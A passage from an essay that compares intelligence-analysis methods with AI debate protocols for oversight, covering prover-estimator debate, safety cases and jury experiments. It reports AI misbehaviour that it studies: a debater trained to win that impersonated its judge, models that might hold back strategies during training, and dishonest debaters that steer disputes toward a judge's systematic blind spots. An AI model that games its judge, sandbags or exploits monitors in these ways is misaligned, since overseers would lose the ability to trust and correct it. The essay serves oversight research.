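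Prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the opponent's task. A prover, Alice, splits the main claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, only gives each subclaim a probability and does not have to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent probability of being true. Since nine of the ten are true, Alice cannot expect to profit by betting against any of these probabilities. She could profit if she knew which subclaim was false. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, without using much more computation than she does.

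This protection has a drawback, because Bob can also defeat a sound argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. Suppose an argument needs all ten of its independent subclaims to be true. If Bob lowers the probability of each from 99 to 90 per cent, the chance that all ten are true falls from about 90 to 35 per cent. If the argument needs only six of the ten, the same change leaves its chance of success above 99 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this second kind of argument stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims do not change the conclusion. Alice can win with a true claim only if she can find a stable argument for it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

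Their main theorem originally defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it. They could find it because the theorem stated its assumptions exactly. Nobody could check ACH this way, because Heuer never defined what it means for evidence to be "consistent" with a hypothesis.

The theory also covers a limited range of questions. Its main results concern yes-or-no questions whose right answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone could check step by step with the help of human judgement. Whether a program is correct may be such a question. Because forecasts such as whether Egypt will attack next month have no such proof, the theory gives little support to using debate for intelligence analysts' forecasts or for similar forecasts by AI systems.

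### Thousands of trials and debaters that learn

AI researchers can also test their methods on a scale that is impossible with analysts. An experiment needs about 4,100 independent verdicts in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 63 per cent. The British trial of ACH had only 50 analysts. But this advantage applies mainly to AI judges, because human verdicts are still slow and expensive to collect. Such tests also require questions with known answers, which are not the questions people most need help with.

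Developers can also train debaters, whereas a manager who appoints a devil's advocate has to accept that person's skill and the group's reaction. In experiments with hidden texts, judges became more accurate when developers trained the debaters to win. But in mathematics, a model trained against an AI judge without an opponent learned to impersonate the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that it wrote remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Training reinforces any behavior that wins, including tricks that exploit a weakness in the judge.

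### Random errors and errors that a debater can exploit

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent would work in an offline data centre that the company resets after each run. The argument makes four claims:

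1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well is mostly honest.
3. Continued training during use keeps it from becoming much less honest.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The fourth claim is demanding because Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent coordinates all its errors to do as much harm as possible. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 1 per cent are bad, the company must show that those 100 bad actions could not do unacceptable harm even when coordinated in this way.

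The argument also assumes that the models do not hold back good strategies during training, that the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, and that people's verdicts are reliable enough. Buhl and colleagues state that nobody can yet make a strong case on this basis, and they expect the third assumption to be among the hardest to satisfy. They also point out that prover-estimator debate may miss a debater who uses a word with different meanings in different subclaims.

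*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that work of this kind borrows the name of safety cases but departs from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce particular hazards. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which identifies a specific harm and includes a plan for retraining during use. But a method with a good record in one field will not necessarily work in another just because it keeps the same name, and this applies equally to ACH and devil's advocacy.

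Buhl and colleagues distinguish between random errors by the judge, which should cancel out over the course of training, and systematic ones, which will not. Suppose a judge rules correctly 80 per cent of the time on every kind of claim. Over 1,000 debates, honesty wins about 800, so training still favours it. A second judge is right about 95 per cent of claims but always wrong about the other 5 per cent, perhaps those that come with impressive statistics. If a dishonest debater can steer the dispute in 20 directions, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of ending in a claim that this judge gets wrong, the chance that at least one does is

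1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The second judge is more accurate on average but easier to exploit, and training rewards the debater for finding the way to do it.

Repeating a check does not correct for a bias that affects every check. Buhl and colleagues propose debating each of the agent's research papers several times and using it only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 20 per cent chance of passing each check and the errors are independent, its chance of passing five is about 0.03 per cent. But a false paper that passes the first check because of a shared bias will also pass the other four.

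The theory thus helps identify which findings about human judgement matter most for debate. An analyst who skips a row of the matrix at random would be a minor problem as a judge, but confirmation bias is more serious because it pushes verdicts in a predictable direction. In the experiment on unfamiliar science, people who began with a false general belief were still wrong more than half the time after reading a debate. AI judges have predictable leanings too. Elasky and colleagues examined 20 combinations of task, model and format, and in 14 of them at least 70 per cent of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong solutions. A model trained against such a judge would gain more by making a faulty solution look sound than by fixing it.

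### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have proposed a form of debate that tolerates some systematic errors by the judge, even if nobody knows where they are. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob, who argues against it, may replace the judge's ruling with any answer, but only on a small fraction ε of the questions the judge might face. If ε is 5 per cent, Alice needs an argument that would survive even if the judge were wrong about the 5 per cent of questions where errors would damage it most. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win if and only if such an argument exists. Bob cannot list in advance every ruling he would replace, so a saved copy of him would decide each case, and the researchers would sample its decisions to check that it stayed within the limit.

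It is hard to decide which set of questions the 5 per cent limit should apply to. Human judges may be right about 95 per cent of the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters may steer nearly every dispute towards strange questions in the other 5 per cent. If the limit instead applies to the questions that debates produce, somebody has to know how often people are wrong about those. The researchers suggest paying for larger teams of experts to estimate the error rate, or raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. The second method would show how much protection is possible while the system remains useful, but not how much the judge needs.

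Another proposal is to use several judges. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show theoretically that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues' own experiments with AI juries offer some support. In panels of seven that mixed models and personalities, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 per cent, which could be due to chance. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent.

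These results resemble the finding that human groups choose better when their members actually disagree, though this comparison is an inference. The experiments do not show whether diverse juries would resist a debater that looked for their weaknesses, because the debaters defended fixed claims and were not trained against these judges.

### Problems that agencies do not have

The gap in ability between an overseer and an AI system may keep growing. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of this gap by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving or evading it. They measured ability in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a player rated 400 points below an opponent has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. They then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each one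 checked a somewhat stronger model that then became the next overseer. The chain succeeds only if every check does, so three checks that each succeed 80 per cent of the time would all succeed 51 per cent of the time.

With a total gap of 400 points in general ability between the overseer and the system overseen, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, where the judge was the overseer. It was between 9 and 14 per cent for the other three games (a party game about hidden identities, a search for sabotage in code and a simulated escape). The rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger. Debate did best because, on most sets of questions, more capable judges performed better but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Still, a failure rate of about half is far worse than the standards that Engels and colleagues cite for other dangerous technologies,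 such as less than one case of core damage per reactor in 10,000 years.

These are rough estimates from simple games. For debate, they assume that both models argue in earnest and do not cooperate to deceive the judge. They also assume that each new overseer is more capable than the last, which is possible for AI judges but not for people.

Other evidence suggests that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. Carro and colleagues tentatively conclude this from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, in which debate could make judges less accurate if they were much weaker than the debaters or were the same model. In their own study, the small open model Gemma-3-4B was right 72 per cent of the time before reading debates and 48 per cent afterwards. But people improved, even though the debaters presumably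 knew far more than they did, so a single measure of ability cannot fully explain when debate helps. A longer debate may also make up for some weakness in the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model with a deliberately weakened judge, adding a reply to the critic nearly restored the accuracy reached with the ordinary judge and no reply.

Copies of one model also share blind spots to an extent that is unlikely among analysts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that, on one test, the errors of AI judges that were copies of a Qwen3 model had a correlation of at least 0.94. Adding members to a jury reduces the scatter in its average vote only to the level of 1/ρ independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At that correlation, any number of copies is equivalent to at most 1.06 independent judges. For copies of the MiniMax models, with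 correlations of about 0.7, the limit is about 1.4.

Mixing models from different developers did not make their errors independent either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61 per cent, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge. CIA analysts who join a red cell may also bring the agency's assumptions, but they have different memories and careers, and some may privately disagree with the official view.

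An AI reviewer may also hold back. Buhl and colleagues warn that a model might avoid a good strategy during training so that training does not reinforce it. For instance, it might never use a strong counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Debate fails if the opponent sees a flaw and does not mention it. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out reliably. One of their early ideas is to train one debater further while leaving the other unchanged. If the unchanged debater's rewards hardly fall, that is evidence that it had not been holding back. Human reviewers may hold back too, but an agency employs many of them, whereas a company could use one model for every review.

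Even a willing AI system can be hard to judge. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) that AI systems can solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways. An analyst who has worked with a colleague for years has some idea which of that colleague's claims to check, but someone overseeing a new model has much less basis for deciding this.

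### The cases side by side

The table sets some of the main experiments on analysts and groups beside those on AI oversight.

| Case | Who judged | Comparison group | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACH, British trial | Analysts | Analysts using their own methods | Accuracy | No significant difference |
| ACH, graffiti cases | Graduates | Graduates without a matrix | Coherence | No improvement |
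| Real disagreement, hidden profile | Groups of three | Groups that agreed at first | Correct choice | Better |
| Devil's advocate, information search | Groups of managers | Groups with real disagreement | One-sided search | Real disagreement reduced it more |
| Debate, hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | People who could not see the text | People without a debate | Accuracy | 88% against 60% |
| Debate, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | People with firm views | The same people after consultancy | Accuracy | 70% against 60% |
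| Debate, unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | Non-experts | Their own earlier answers | Accuracy | 59% against 48%, all debate groups |
| Critic, code and logic (Elasky and colleagues) | Weaker AI models | Judges who heard only the proposer | Macro-F1 | 14 to 16 points better in 3 of 5 pairings |
| Critic during training (Kenton and colleagues) | Weaker AI model | Training without a critic | Solver's peak accuracy | 74.7% against 72.6% |
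| Research on GPT-4's answers (Recchia and colleagues) | Freelancers | Accepting every answer | Accuracy | 73 to 74% against 75% |

Debate looks much better than ACH in the table, but the comparison groups differ. The analysts without ACH had all the evidence and could work as they liked, while the people without a debate in the hidden-story experiment had only the question. ACH would probably have looked good too if researchers had compared it with answering before seeing any evidence.

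The clearest pattern is that procedures tend to help when they give the judge something new. ACH rearranges evidence the analyst already has, while a hidden profile, a debate about an unseen story or a critic that is better than the judge at finding faults can supply a fact or an objection the judge lacked. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it provides missing information rather than when it has to overturn a belief. Extending this to analysts is an inference, and there are exceptions. The freelancers found plenty of new information online and still did no better than GPT-4, and groups that shared more information with GPT-4o's help did not make significantly better decisions. New information may help only when it bears on the point in dispute and the judge can check it.

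If this explanation is right, the poor results for ACH are not a reason to expect debate to fail, but the findings about confirmation bias and shared error still apply to the people and models that judge it. Elasky and colleagues recommend that before using debate on a new kind of task, developers check whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An agency could make the same check on a devil's advocate, although Nemeth's experiments suggest that a dissenter can help a group even when mistaken.

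Nobody appears to have tested the two sets of methods on the same people and questions. Researchers could give everyone the same case files and an AI system's answers, including some with errors that the files could reveal, then randomly assign each person an ACH matrix, a debate, a critique or the same amount of time to read. The experiment would show whether a method's success depends on the procedure or on the information it gives the judge.
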